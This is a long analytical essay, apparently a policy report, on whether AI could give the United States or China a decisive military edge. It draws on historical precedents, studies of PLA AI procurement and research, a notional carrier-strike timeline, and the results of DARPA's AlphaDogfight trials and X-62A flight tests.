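Sceptics cite this work as evidence of delay, but it also describes a large advantage for countries that complete the change. Before the First World War, Russia was fairly close to Britain in submarines, a narrow technology that needs only a few specialists. But it was far behind in electrical communications, because it had no leading electrical companies and imported important parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had just 25 telephones, and its radio operators could not encrypt messages properly. The Germans learned its marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia had other problems at Tannenberg and fought on for three more years, so the battle is evidence of a serious disadvantage rather than a decisive one.

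In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that an innovation spreads slowly when it is expensive or requires an armed force to reorganise. High costs exclude poor countries, but the need to reorganise can also exclude rich and successful ones, whose officers have built their careers on the existing way of fighting. AI software is cheap to copy, but Ding and Dafoe note Horowitz's warning that only the wealthiest countries could afford the computing power for its more advanced uses.

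Scharre gives a recent example of resistance to reorganising. A stealthy combat drone could have greatly extended the reach of American aircraft carriers, but deck space is limited, so every drone would have replaced a crewed fighter. The US Navy instead turned its carrier drone into a tanker that refuels crewed fighters. Scharre attributes this decision to a wish to save pilots' jobs.

Two of the sceptics' arguments, that rivals copy AI models quickly and that militaries adopt them slowly, partly cancel each other. If two countries have the same models throughout but one reorganises its forces by 2032 and the other by 2038, the first has an advantage for six years. Slow adoption makes a decisive lead less likely to appear soon, but it also helps preserve a lead once it appears.

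Believers have replied that AI itself will speed up adoption. Anthropic, which sells AI models and wants tighter export controls, wrote that a government could field a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". It also expects advanced models to shorten research and development in chips, materials and biotechnology.

Ding answered in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, that the figure of weeks came from a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine and that people have overhyped AI in drones there. He concedes that AI could break the historical pattern if it speeds up its own development and spread. His counterexample is an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a software product. For a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and had to redesign their jobs around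 supervising agents. Ding asks readers to imagine a whole army doing the same.

The example supports both sides, since the three engineers did reorganise and get their product. AI should speed up the software and staff work involved in adoption, such as connecting old databases, writing manuals and running simulated exercises. It will do less to speed up building ships, training crews at sea or persuading admirals. Suppose a ten-year change consists of four years of software and staff work and six of building and training. If AI made the software and staff work ten times faster, the change would still take 6.4 years.

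Urgency may matter more than software in how fast a military adopts AI. Scharre writes that the Pentagon took years to respond seriously to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority in 2007. A country that thinks it is about to lose a war could therefore adopt AI much faster than estimates based on peacetime suggest.

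### Copying, countering and the limits of parity

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become too complex for a country to catch up with the leading powers by copying them. A century ago, this was possible. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. Combat aircraft show how much complexity has grown since then. They had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

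Complexity grows much faster than the number of parts, because any part may interfere with any other. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of them, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to know which ones do, and they learn much of this by building earlier aircraft, which gives them experience a spy can't get from stolen blueprints. Gilli and Gilli contrast imperial Germany's quick success in building battleships equal to Britain's *Dreadnought* with China's long struggle to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

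Gilli and Gilli's argument counts against expecting China to overtake the United States easily, or even to match it easily. How far it applies to AI depends on what a rival has to copy. A trained model is a file, and distillation lets a company imitate a model's answers without its makers' experience. But the aircraft, missiles and sensors that a model directs are the kind of machines Gilli and Gilli consider hard to copy, so a country could match its rival's models and still have worse weapons. AI may make these weapons easier to copy too, since Gilli and Gilli blame software for most of the delays in advanced weapons and AI now writes software well.

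A weaker power may not need to copy its rival's weapons to avoid defeat. Gilli and Gilli acknowledge that countermeasures can be very effective, but say that they only cancel the benefits of an enemy's innovation. That is enough for a country that only wants to avoid defeat, though not for one that wants its own aircraft carriers or stealth fighters. Their evidence shows that a lead in making certain weapons can last for decades, but not that the lead lets a country impose its will.

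Being first with a new military technology can even hurt the leading country. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, it gained a temporary monopoly on the best type of battleship but also made its own large fleet of older ones obsolete. One retired admiral called this "the moral and material scrapping of the Fleet", according to the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy*. Today the United States similarly has the most to lose if AI makes human-reliant forces obsolete, because its own are the strongest in the world.

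Scharre makes the fullest case that no lasting lead is possible. The United States was far ahead in stealth and guided weapons because its own defence programmes developed the technology. Cheap drones, by contrast, rely on technology made for hobbyists, a market dominated by the Chinese company DJI, and AI comes from commercial companies whose advances spread around the world within months. Scharre concludes that the United States has no discernible advantage in these technologies and will not be able to gain one. He therefore sees the contest as one over adoption, as in the 1920s and 1930s, when all the main powers had tanks, submarines and aircraft and the question was who would use them best.

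His essay also contains the best argument against this conclusion. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age and writes that a country's total computing power will determine its AI power. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If Scharre is right, two countries with identical models would then still be far from equal in AI, because one could run 11 times as many copies to search satellite images, test attack plans or look for flaws in enemy software. Some of the extra copies would find nothing new, so the military advantage would be smaller than 11 to 1.

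He allows for a temporary lead, and thinks that restrictions on chips and distillation could extend it from three months to 18. Believers can ask whether that might be enough. Scharre (2015), in *Disruptive Change in Warfare*, told the US Senate that "even a small edge in capability can lead to dramatically different outcomes", such as when one side's missile has a slightly longer range. That is true of a single engagement, but the same testimony described a cycle of innovations and countermeasures. A country that wants to benefit from an 18-month lead has to start its war, or make its threat, before its rivals develop countermeasures.

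### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. No country has had a clearer lead in a powerful weapon, and nobody could doubt that the weapon worked. Yet in those four years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

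The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked because the United States had barely turned the bomb into a usable military force. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A large team needed around two days to assemble each one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would do enormous damage but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

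The lead also ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and Soviet engineers built a close copy. Gilli and Gilli consider this kind of imitation much harder today, though a model's stolen parameters might be easier to use than a stolen bomb design, since the thief would not have to build a plutonium industry.

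Believers can object that the United States never seriously tried to use its nuclear monopoly, and that a more ruthless government could have done more with it. The United States demobilised most of its forces after 1945, built bombs slowly, and had no wish to start another world war. This objection fairly limits the precedent, which shows that even a complete monopoly does not automatically produce obedience but leaves open what a government could do if it prepared from the start to exploit one. But the American lead in AI in late 2026 is a matter of months, with China using similar technology throughout, so such a government would have much less to exploit.

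### The Gulf War and Biddle's explanation

The Gulf War of 1991 is a better precedent for those who believe AI will be decisive. Some 795,000 coalition troops defeated an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand in six weeks, and about 240 of them were killed, fewer than one in 3,000. Many observers concluded that technology had transformed war. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology had done so only in combination with a large difference in skill between the two sides.

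Biddle drew on the battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade with very small losses. These Iraqis stood and fought, but they had piled sand around their tanks, which marked their positions and did not stop American shells, and they had failed to post lookouts to warn of an attack. American crews with thermal sights saw them through blowing sand and fired first. In Biddle's computer simulation of the battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis did not make these mistakes, even though American equipment stayed the same. He concluded that advanced technology had made Iraqi errors very damaging, and that neither alone would have produced such a one-sided result.

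He turned this into a general theory in *Military Power* (2004). Since the end of the First World War, skilled armies have survived ever deadlier weapons by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups while other troops suppress the enemy's fire, and keeping reserves in depth. On this theory, better weapons do most damage to armies that cannot do these things, so a technological lead is worth much less against a skilled opponent.

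Scharre cites Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years. He argues from this that most wars are fought with roughly equal technology, so how each side fights makes the difference. But because large gaps were rare in these wars, the finding doesn't show that a large gap would have little effect. Three years is also a bigger gap in AI than in tanks, because an AI model falls several generations behind in that time while a tank is still nearly new.

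The American advantage in these weapons lasted, as Gilli and Gilli would expect. Twelve years later, US forces took Baghdad in three weeks, although a long insurgency followed. If AI is mainly an improvement to complex aircraft, missiles and sensors, the Gulf War suggests that a lead could last for many years and be devastating against a badly trained army. China would be a much stronger opponent than Iraq, but it has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how skilled its forces would be.

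Biddle's theory could also support the view that AI will be decisive. The Iraqis lacked skill, and software might supply some of it by showing a tank crew where to dig in, when to move and which approach nobody is watching. The first army with such software could gain the combination of technology and skill that Biddle found in the 1991 Gulf War. But the software would help badly trained armies most, and if it spread to them, it would remove the weakness that made that war so one-sided.

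### Who profits from talk of a race

Some sceptics add that the people who call AI decisive make money from the idea. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across nearly all tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The national commission that Schmidt chaired, which included many industry insiders, asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

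These interests are a good reason to discount what the companies say, but they are not evidence that the companies are wrong. A company that sells military AI will call it decisive whether or not it is, so its claim provides almost no evidence either way. Transformer also acknowledges that some advocates are sincere.

Other participants in the debate have interests too. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls "misguided". Officers whose careers depend on crewed aircraft have reasons to find fault with drones. Aaron Estes, who told The Cipher Brief that deployment and integration matter more than model quality once models are good enough, works for a security company. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two research centres involved in the debate over export controls, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

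Transformer has stronger evidence that does not depend on anyone's motives. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention artificial general intelligence, and its economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. This is a reason to doubt that China is racing towards the same goal as the American companies. It does not settle whether AI could be decisive, since a country can suffer from being behind in a technology even if nobody has declared a race, as Russia did with telephones at Tannenberg.

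## China's programme to build AI into its armed forces

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have had an official goal of adopting AI for years, even though the country's economic planners may not be racing towards artificial general intelligence. In 2020 President Xi Jinping, who also heads the commission that runs the PLA, described its modernisation as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", aimed at creating a world-class force by mid-century. Mechanization means having modern ships, aircraft and tanks in numbers that match other major powers. Informatization means connecting them with sensors and data links, so that one unit can use what another detects. Intelligentization means building AI into weapons, command and logistics. The stages overlap. The PLA has made significant progress in the first two, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a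 Foreign Affairs essay by researchers at CSET.

Some Chinese officers hope AI will put the PLA ahead of its rivals. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that intelligentization should create a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. The idea is that if AI changes how wars are fought, America's long head start in the older way of fighting will matter less. PLA doctrine also treats an enemy force as a network to be paralysed by strikes on its communications, sensors and command posts, and calls for using AI to find the weak points.

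Xi's three stages limit how far China could leap ahead in this way. A country can't skip informatization and go straight to AI, because software that recognises ships needs satellites to photograph them and links to carry the pictures. The official goal is also more modest than Fu's. Xi set a deadline about thirty years away, which would be an unlikely choice if the government expected AI to give it a decisive lead within a few years. However, he set it before the recent jump in what AI can do.

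### What PLA researchers write about

In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work out the PLA's priorities from its own publications. They collected more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA links, dated January 2024 to July 2025, and added officers' public statements and press reports. They could get only the abstracts of many of the journal articles.

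Most of the research was about the kill chain. PLA engineers were working on spotting small drones in images, recognising flight patterns, sharpening underwater images, steering missiles in the last stretch before the target, and telling attack drones from decoys. Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, the headquarters opposite Taiwan, described a command system that would work much like a ride-hailing app. Commanders would send out a live list of targets without deciding in advance which weapons should hit them. Software would then estimate how much damage each available weapon could do and assign weapons to targets.

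Such a system would have to combine information from land, sea, air, space, radio signals and computer networks. PLA authors say this information now sits in separate systems. They also want groups of machines to cooperate, especially drone swarms that plan routes, hold formation and divide targets among themselves. All of this needs data links that keep working under attack. PLA engineers are still publishing on limited bandwidth, delays and jamming, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that communication remains a serious problem for the PLA.

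There are fewer studies of AI in logistics but more concrete reports of its use. Army, navy and air force units say they use AI to manage warehouses, and researchers are trying to predict how much fuel aircraft will need and when parts will fail. One group proposed humanoid robots that would carry 3D printers onto the battlefield and make spare parts there, but admitted that the robots' power supply, movement and software were not good enough yet.

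PLA writers also acknowledge that the PLA has little real data on complex air combat or on what sensors pick up under water. As remedies, they suggest more exercises, simulated data, and algorithms that can learn from fewer examples. Another concern is whether commanders can use AI well. An article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' main newspaper, compared AI to a violin and warned that "what really matters is the skill of the player". Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model can't take responsibility, its users must know what to ask it and what it can't do.

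Others expect AI to create new vulnerabilities. An enemy could exploit hidden backdoors, bomb the computing centres and power stations that AI depends on, or feed it fake signals, maps and videos. Even without enemy interference, the software could trap officers in "information cocoons", where they consider only the explanations it offers. Two of these writers concluded that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

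Western sceptics raise much the same objections, so the PLA is aware of them as it adopts AI. But Wang and colleagues found very little on whether AI could make a war escalate. They couldn't tell whether PLA researchers neglect the subject or discuss it only in classified journals.

### From request to fielded unit

Unlike journal articles, which reflect researchers' interests, purchasing documents show what the armed forces will pay for. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

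The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines by their sound, work out satellites' orbits, see through camouflage and translate Ukrainian documents. In one request, it asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another described a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and swap the faces of people on film. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the PLA was persistently interested in countering American strengths at sea and in space.

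Many of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and expects many projects to fail. They don't know which projects produced anything that worked.

Contract awards are consistent with this. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contracts from the same two years, awarded to 1,560 organisations. Only 338 of these organisations, about one in five, won more than one contract. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading winners, which suggests that the PLA is trying out commercial suppliers more than relying on them.

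People who describe China's progress often mix together things that the PLA has asked for, tested, displayed and put to use.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Controlling more than 80 aircraft over 200 miles | The PLA wants this |
| Prototype | One operator directing more than 200 drones, on state television in January 2026 | It has worked in a demonstration |
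| Parade item | Underwater drones, and autonomous jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters, in September 2025 | The vehicle exists, though its software may not be ready |
| Fielded system | AI for managing stock in military warehouses | Ordinary units report using it |

Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI in combat to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate machines, and no concrete applications. The PLA has good reasons to hide such systems, so their absence from open sources is weak evidence that they don't exist. But the PLA also publicises its capabilities, as the parade and the television programme show, and it would have reason to hint at a working combat network to deter the United States.

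Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *China's War Wolves*, argue that the PLA's four-legged robots, known as "robotic wolves", show how China turns commercial technology into combat power and are not propaganda props. China's robot and drone industries make this plausible. Probasco and colleagues did find requests for robotic dogs, though for observation and surveillance. The PLA may also be building the wrong things. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA's long investment in AI swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably skewing what it learns from Ukraine and the Middle East.

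Organisational changes are harder to show off than new equipment, and they may be better evidence of adoption. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and in 2025 it gave the force its own engineering university, with courses in subjects such as big data and computer vision. Sceptics say that a military revolution needs new organisations as well as new technology, and China has at least begun to build one such organisation.

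### A missile aimed at an aircraft carrier

A strike on an American aircraft carrier far out in the Pacific is a good test of what AI could do for the PLA. China has the DF-26, a ballistic missile with a range of thousands of kilometres, and a full-size carrier target on a desert range in Xinjiang. The difficult part is finding the real ship and tracking it until the missile arrives. The times below are invented to show where AI would help.

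| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A satellite photographs the sea and sends the images down | 10 | 10 |
| Analysts or software find a ship and recognise it as a carrier | 25 | 2 |
| They match it with radar and radio signals and project its course | 10 | 1 |
| Staff choose a weapon and plan the shot | 10 | 2 |
| A commander approves the shot | 10 | 10 |
| The missile flies to the target | 15 | 15 |
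| Total | 80 | 40 |

AI saves the most time in the early steps of targeting. An ocean image is mostly empty water, and software can search it far faster than people can. The PLA has asked for models of normal shipping traffic, based on the position signals that merchant ships broadcast, which could help software pick out a large vessel that appears on radar but isn't broadcasting. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for finding, locating and tracking targets, so the PLA is putting its effort where AI should help most. A few requests were for assessing damage after a strike, which helps the commander decide whether to fire again.

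A carrier moving at 30 knots covers 74 kilometres in 80 minutes and 37 kilometres in 40. It can turn in any direction, so it could be anywhere within a circle of that radius. Halving the time cuts the circle's area to a quarter, from about 17,000 square kilometres to 4,300.

AI can't make the missile fly faster. Even if a commander fired as soon as the carrier was sighted, the ship could travel 14 kilometres during the 15-minute flight and be anywhere in an area of 600 square kilometres. The missile therefore needs new directions on the way, or its own sensor that can search a wide area. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, thinks very long-range strikes would be difficult or impossible in some cases without updates after launch. AI can also help by predicting the ship's course and passing the track from one sensor to the next. Meanwhile, US forces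 would be jamming the links, blinding satellites and sending out decoys.

The commander's approval takes up a quarter of the 40 minutes with AI, compared with an eighth of the 80 without it. The better the software gets, the more the result depends on how quickly a Chinese headquarters can decide. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, doubt that the PLA is good at this. Drawing partly on interviews with American, Asian and Australian personnel who have dealt with the PLA directly, they conclude that it could have serious trouble with targets it has not planned for, which would include a moving carrier.

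### The warnings of December 2026

A kill web links many sensors and weapons so that any sensor can guide any weapon. An enemy has to break many connections to stop it, whereas a kill chain that depends on one satellite and one missile battery fails if either is lost. The United States has spent years working on its own version, the Joint Fires Network.

At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said that China had built a counterpart and was adding AI and quantum computing "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined", mostly within the past year. Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, so he probably sees classified evidence. But he gave no details that an outsider could check, and politicians at defence conferences rarely play down threats.

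Rounds's warning seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found no concrete use of AI in PLA kill chains, but their material ends in July 2025 and the acceleration he described came mostly afterwards. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are older still. Both accounts could be right if the PLA moved from experiments to a working network in 2026. Alternatively, Rounds may have been describing a network that exists but has never had to track a manoeuvring ship through jamming.

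On the same panel, Horacio Rozanski, who runs the defence contractor Booz Allen, said that a country adding AI to its firing networks would use Nvidia's advanced chips. His company sells AI and cybersecurity, but there is other evidence that the PLA wants American technology. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was looking for American-designed chips despite export controls. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that researchers in China had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic for defence work.

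A shortage of chips would hurt some military uses of AI more than others. A program that recognises ships in satellite images can be fairly small, and a state could train it on a modest number of chips. Large models that plan a campaign or test thousands of possible attacks need far more computing power. The shortage may therefore limit China's planning models more than its ship-recognition programs, which are the greater threat to an aircraft carrier.

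The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power dates from December 2025, a year before Rounds spoke. It says that in 2024 China "tested essential components" of its options for invading Taiwan, including exercises to strike American forces in the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). It also judges that China had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), which is a much weaker claim than a generational gap. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* likewise expects China's experiments to keep the gap between the two militaries narrow, and suggests that advantages in such technologies may be short-lived. This position is closer to the view that AI spreads until the main powers are level than to Allison and Schmidt's thesis.

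### Whether AI would make up for weak officers

The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so hardly any of its serving officers have commanded in one. Its press has long criticised their ability. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who can't judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make their own decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. Blasko (2019), a retired US Army officer, told a congressional commission that such self-criticism had become more frequent under Xi and cast doubt on the leadership's confidence in its forces. An army that publicises its faults may also be more likely to fix them, and Jones and colleagues find that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

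Politics makes the problem harder to fix. PLA units have a political commissar alongside the military commander, which strengthens the Communist Party's control but could cause delay and confusion in battle. Timothy Heath, a RAND researcher quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, argues that the PLA exists mainly to keep the party in power, and that centralising command and promoting officers for loyalty make an army fight worse.

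In 2026 Xi purged Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, along with Liu Zhenli and others. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues that this will hinder the high command and the regional headquarters that would lead large joint operations, but will hardly affect front-line units. In the carrier example, the crew could launch the missile as well as before. The delay would come higher up, where the decision to attack an American carrier would almost certainly be made by people who had just seen their superiors purged.

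*China's AI Arsenal* describes leaders who distrust their own chain of command and hope that decision-support software will compensate for officers' inexperience. With AI, one headquarters could follow hundreds of units instead of a few dozen and give each of them detailed orders. Leaders also need not fear that software will form factions or plan a coup. When a government centralises command because it fears its officers, its forces act more slowly. AI might reduce that delay, so the PLA could gain more from it than an army that already trusts its junior officers.

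Whether this would work in a war depends partly on whether AI favours central control. Burdette and colleagues (2026) examined that question for RAND in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They recommended that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mission command, in which a senior officer sets the goal and local units choose how to reach it. Their recommendation implies that local initiative remains valuable even when forces rely on AI for much of their thinking.

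The simplest reason to agree with them is that a central AI can command only the units it can reach. Jones and colleagues want the United States to attack PLA networks early in a war, partly to set commanders and commissars against each other. A ship that loses contact with headquarters must rely on its own officers and whatever software it carries. American officers have at least trained for this. The PLA's doctrine also prescribes mission command, but Xi's centralisation of power and insistence on party discipline run counter to it, as SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* points out.

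Onboard software could help these officers with two of the five incapables by describing the situation and suggesting where to send forces. It would help least with surprises, because its training data lacks them. An officer who can't judge a situation himself also can't tell when the software is wrong about it. In a recently purged army, he has another reason to follow its advice, because he can blame the software if the attack goes wrong.

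Corruption could make the PLA's AI software less accurate. Jones and colleagues list fabricated maintenance books and falsified training certificates among the PLA's likely problems. A program trained on such maintenance records to predict engine failures will overestimate the condition of engines. Headquarters might then plan a campaign around ships and aircraft that can't leave their bases.

These weaknesses matter less for attacking ships than for invading Taiwan. Finding and hitting ships is a narrow task with a clear goal, and a small number of well-trained people can run it from a few headquarters as long as their communications links work. An invasion would need thousands of junior officers to improvise on beaches and in streets, often out of contact. AI is therefore likely to make the PLA more dangerous to an American fleet well before it makes up for a lack of such officers.

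## AI pilots against human pilots

In August 2020, the Belfer Center published Allison and Schmidt's claim that it would become irresponsible to send a human pilot against an AI. That same month, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) staged such a fight in a simulator, and the AI won every round. Similar software has since flown real fighters, so there is more direct evidence on this claim than on most of the thesis.

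### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA chose eight teams to write software that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to point his aircraft at the other. The teams ranged from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm and had less than a year, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

The two teams that reached the final used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards, and adjusts its settings to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed did this. The simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent, which an untrained program almost never causes, so the team added smaller rewards for getting behind the opponent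 or pointing the aircraft at it, and penalties for flying too low. The team trained one program to manoeuvre for position and two to shoot from any angle, which took up to a month. It then trained a fourth to choose among the three ten times a second. These programs practised against thirty opponents as well as against themselves.

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Its program then fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew using a virtual reality headset. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Heron's program won 5–0, mostly with quick shots as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived the opening passes only in the fifth fight. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's software.

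The result depended on the simulator, which gave each program the exact position, speed and heading of both aircraft. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the trials, call this unrealistic. The aircraft had no missiles, and their guns fired no bullets. Instead, an aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the aircraft's nose.

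These rules rewarded fast, exact aiming. At 1,000 feet the cone is 35 feet across, about the wingspan of an F-16. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cross the whole firing range in 1.4 seconds. Lockheed's program, which moved the controls 50 times a second, could correct its aim about 70 times in that period, while a pilot who takes 0.3 seconds to react could do so four or five times. GTRI, a Georgia Tech institute that entered the trials, pointed out that fighter pilots seldom attempt head-on gun attacks. Air Force rules forbid them in training because of the risk of collision. Heron's program had practised them in a simulator, where collisions were harmless. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called the program's aim "superhuman" but thought the contest was far from real F-16 combat training.

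### From the simulator to real fighters

Software that wins in a simulator can fail elsewhere because of very small changes. Pope and colleagues found that running the same program on a different type of graphics chip changed its outputs by about a millionth. These differences compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss, until the team rounded the numbers.

American tests in real aircraft have mostly used the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Sweden has tested Centaur, an AI from the German company Helsing, on Saab's Gripen E fighter. In every test in the table, the AI flew the aircraft while a pilot sat aboard, ready to take over.

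| Date | Aircraft | Opponent | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | AI flew combat manoeuvres at close and long range |
| September 2023 | X-62A | Crewed F-16, as close as 2,000 feet | No safety pilot had to switch off the AI; no winner announced |
| May 2024 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | "Roughly an even fight" |
| May–June 2025 | Gripen E | Crewed Gripen D on the third of three flights | AI manoeuvred at long range and told the pilot when to fire; no score announced |
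| April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 trainer | 27 intercepts in eight flights, using live infrared data |
| July 2026 (announced) | Standard F-16 with an added kit | None announced | AI flew the aircraft |

The first flights were mainly safety tests of whether a program that had learned by trial and error would respect limits on altitude, distance and firing while flying close to another jet. Engineers made more than 100,000 line changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The program stayed within the limits, but that does not show it could win a fight.

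Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave the closest thing to a score in December 2023. After a DARPA briefing, he said that the AI "wins routinely" in the agency's tests because it reacts in a microsecond, while the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). He overstated the gap, since Lockheed's 2020 program updated its controls only every 20,000 microseconds, but that was still more than ten times faster than a human reaction.

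In May 2024 Kendall rode in the X-62A through ten or twelve mock engagements against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) reported that he called it "roughly an even fight" and said that the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, but that the technology was not quite ready. This was one official's impression of three versions of the software, and Kendall was a strong supporter of military AI. Even so, an even fight is a much weaker result than 5–0. One likely reason is that a real jet takes time to turn however quickly its software decides, so fast reactions matter less than in a contest of head-on aiming.

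Having people aboard may also have held the AI back. According to Task & Purpose, Kendall's flight reached 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. An F-16 can pull 9 g. Designers could build an uncrewed jet to turn harder than a human body can bear, but tests with a pilot in the cockpit can't measure how much that would help.

Like the simulator, these flights also gave the AI information that no enemy would provide. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, by the Air Force test pilot Search (2025), explained that the opposing aircraft sent its own position and motion to the X-62A. This amounted to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors may produce megabits of data every second.

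The April 2026 tests removed part of this advantage. The AI steered towards a T-38 using an infrared sensor in a pod under the X-62A, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). However, an intercept only requires the aircraft to reach a suitable position near its target, which is easier than beating a pilot who is fighting back. Infrared sensors can also lose an aircraft that contrasts too little with the sky. The X-62A was still waiting for its new radar, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026).

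The July 2026 announcement matters more for the adoption of AI pilots than for their combat skill. DARPA (2026) reported that the kit automates a standard F-16's sensors and flight controls without changing the jet's core software, and that the pilot can hand over control with a switch. An air force could fit such a kit to many aircraft, whereas there is only one X-62A.

China has held similar trials and published less about them. In 2021 Chinese state media reported that an AI had shot down Fang Guoyu, a PLA flight team leader, in a simulator. In 2023 researchers in Sichuan reported that a small drone flown by AI took about 90 seconds to beat one flown by a person on the ground. Remote pilots see less than pilots in a cockpit, so this is weak evidence of how AI would do against crewed jets. In November 2025 the PLA's air force released film of its GJ-11 stealth drone flying beside a J-20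 fighter. The two aircraft can evidently fly in formation, but film can't show how much the drone's software decides.

### Why dogfights are a small part of air combat

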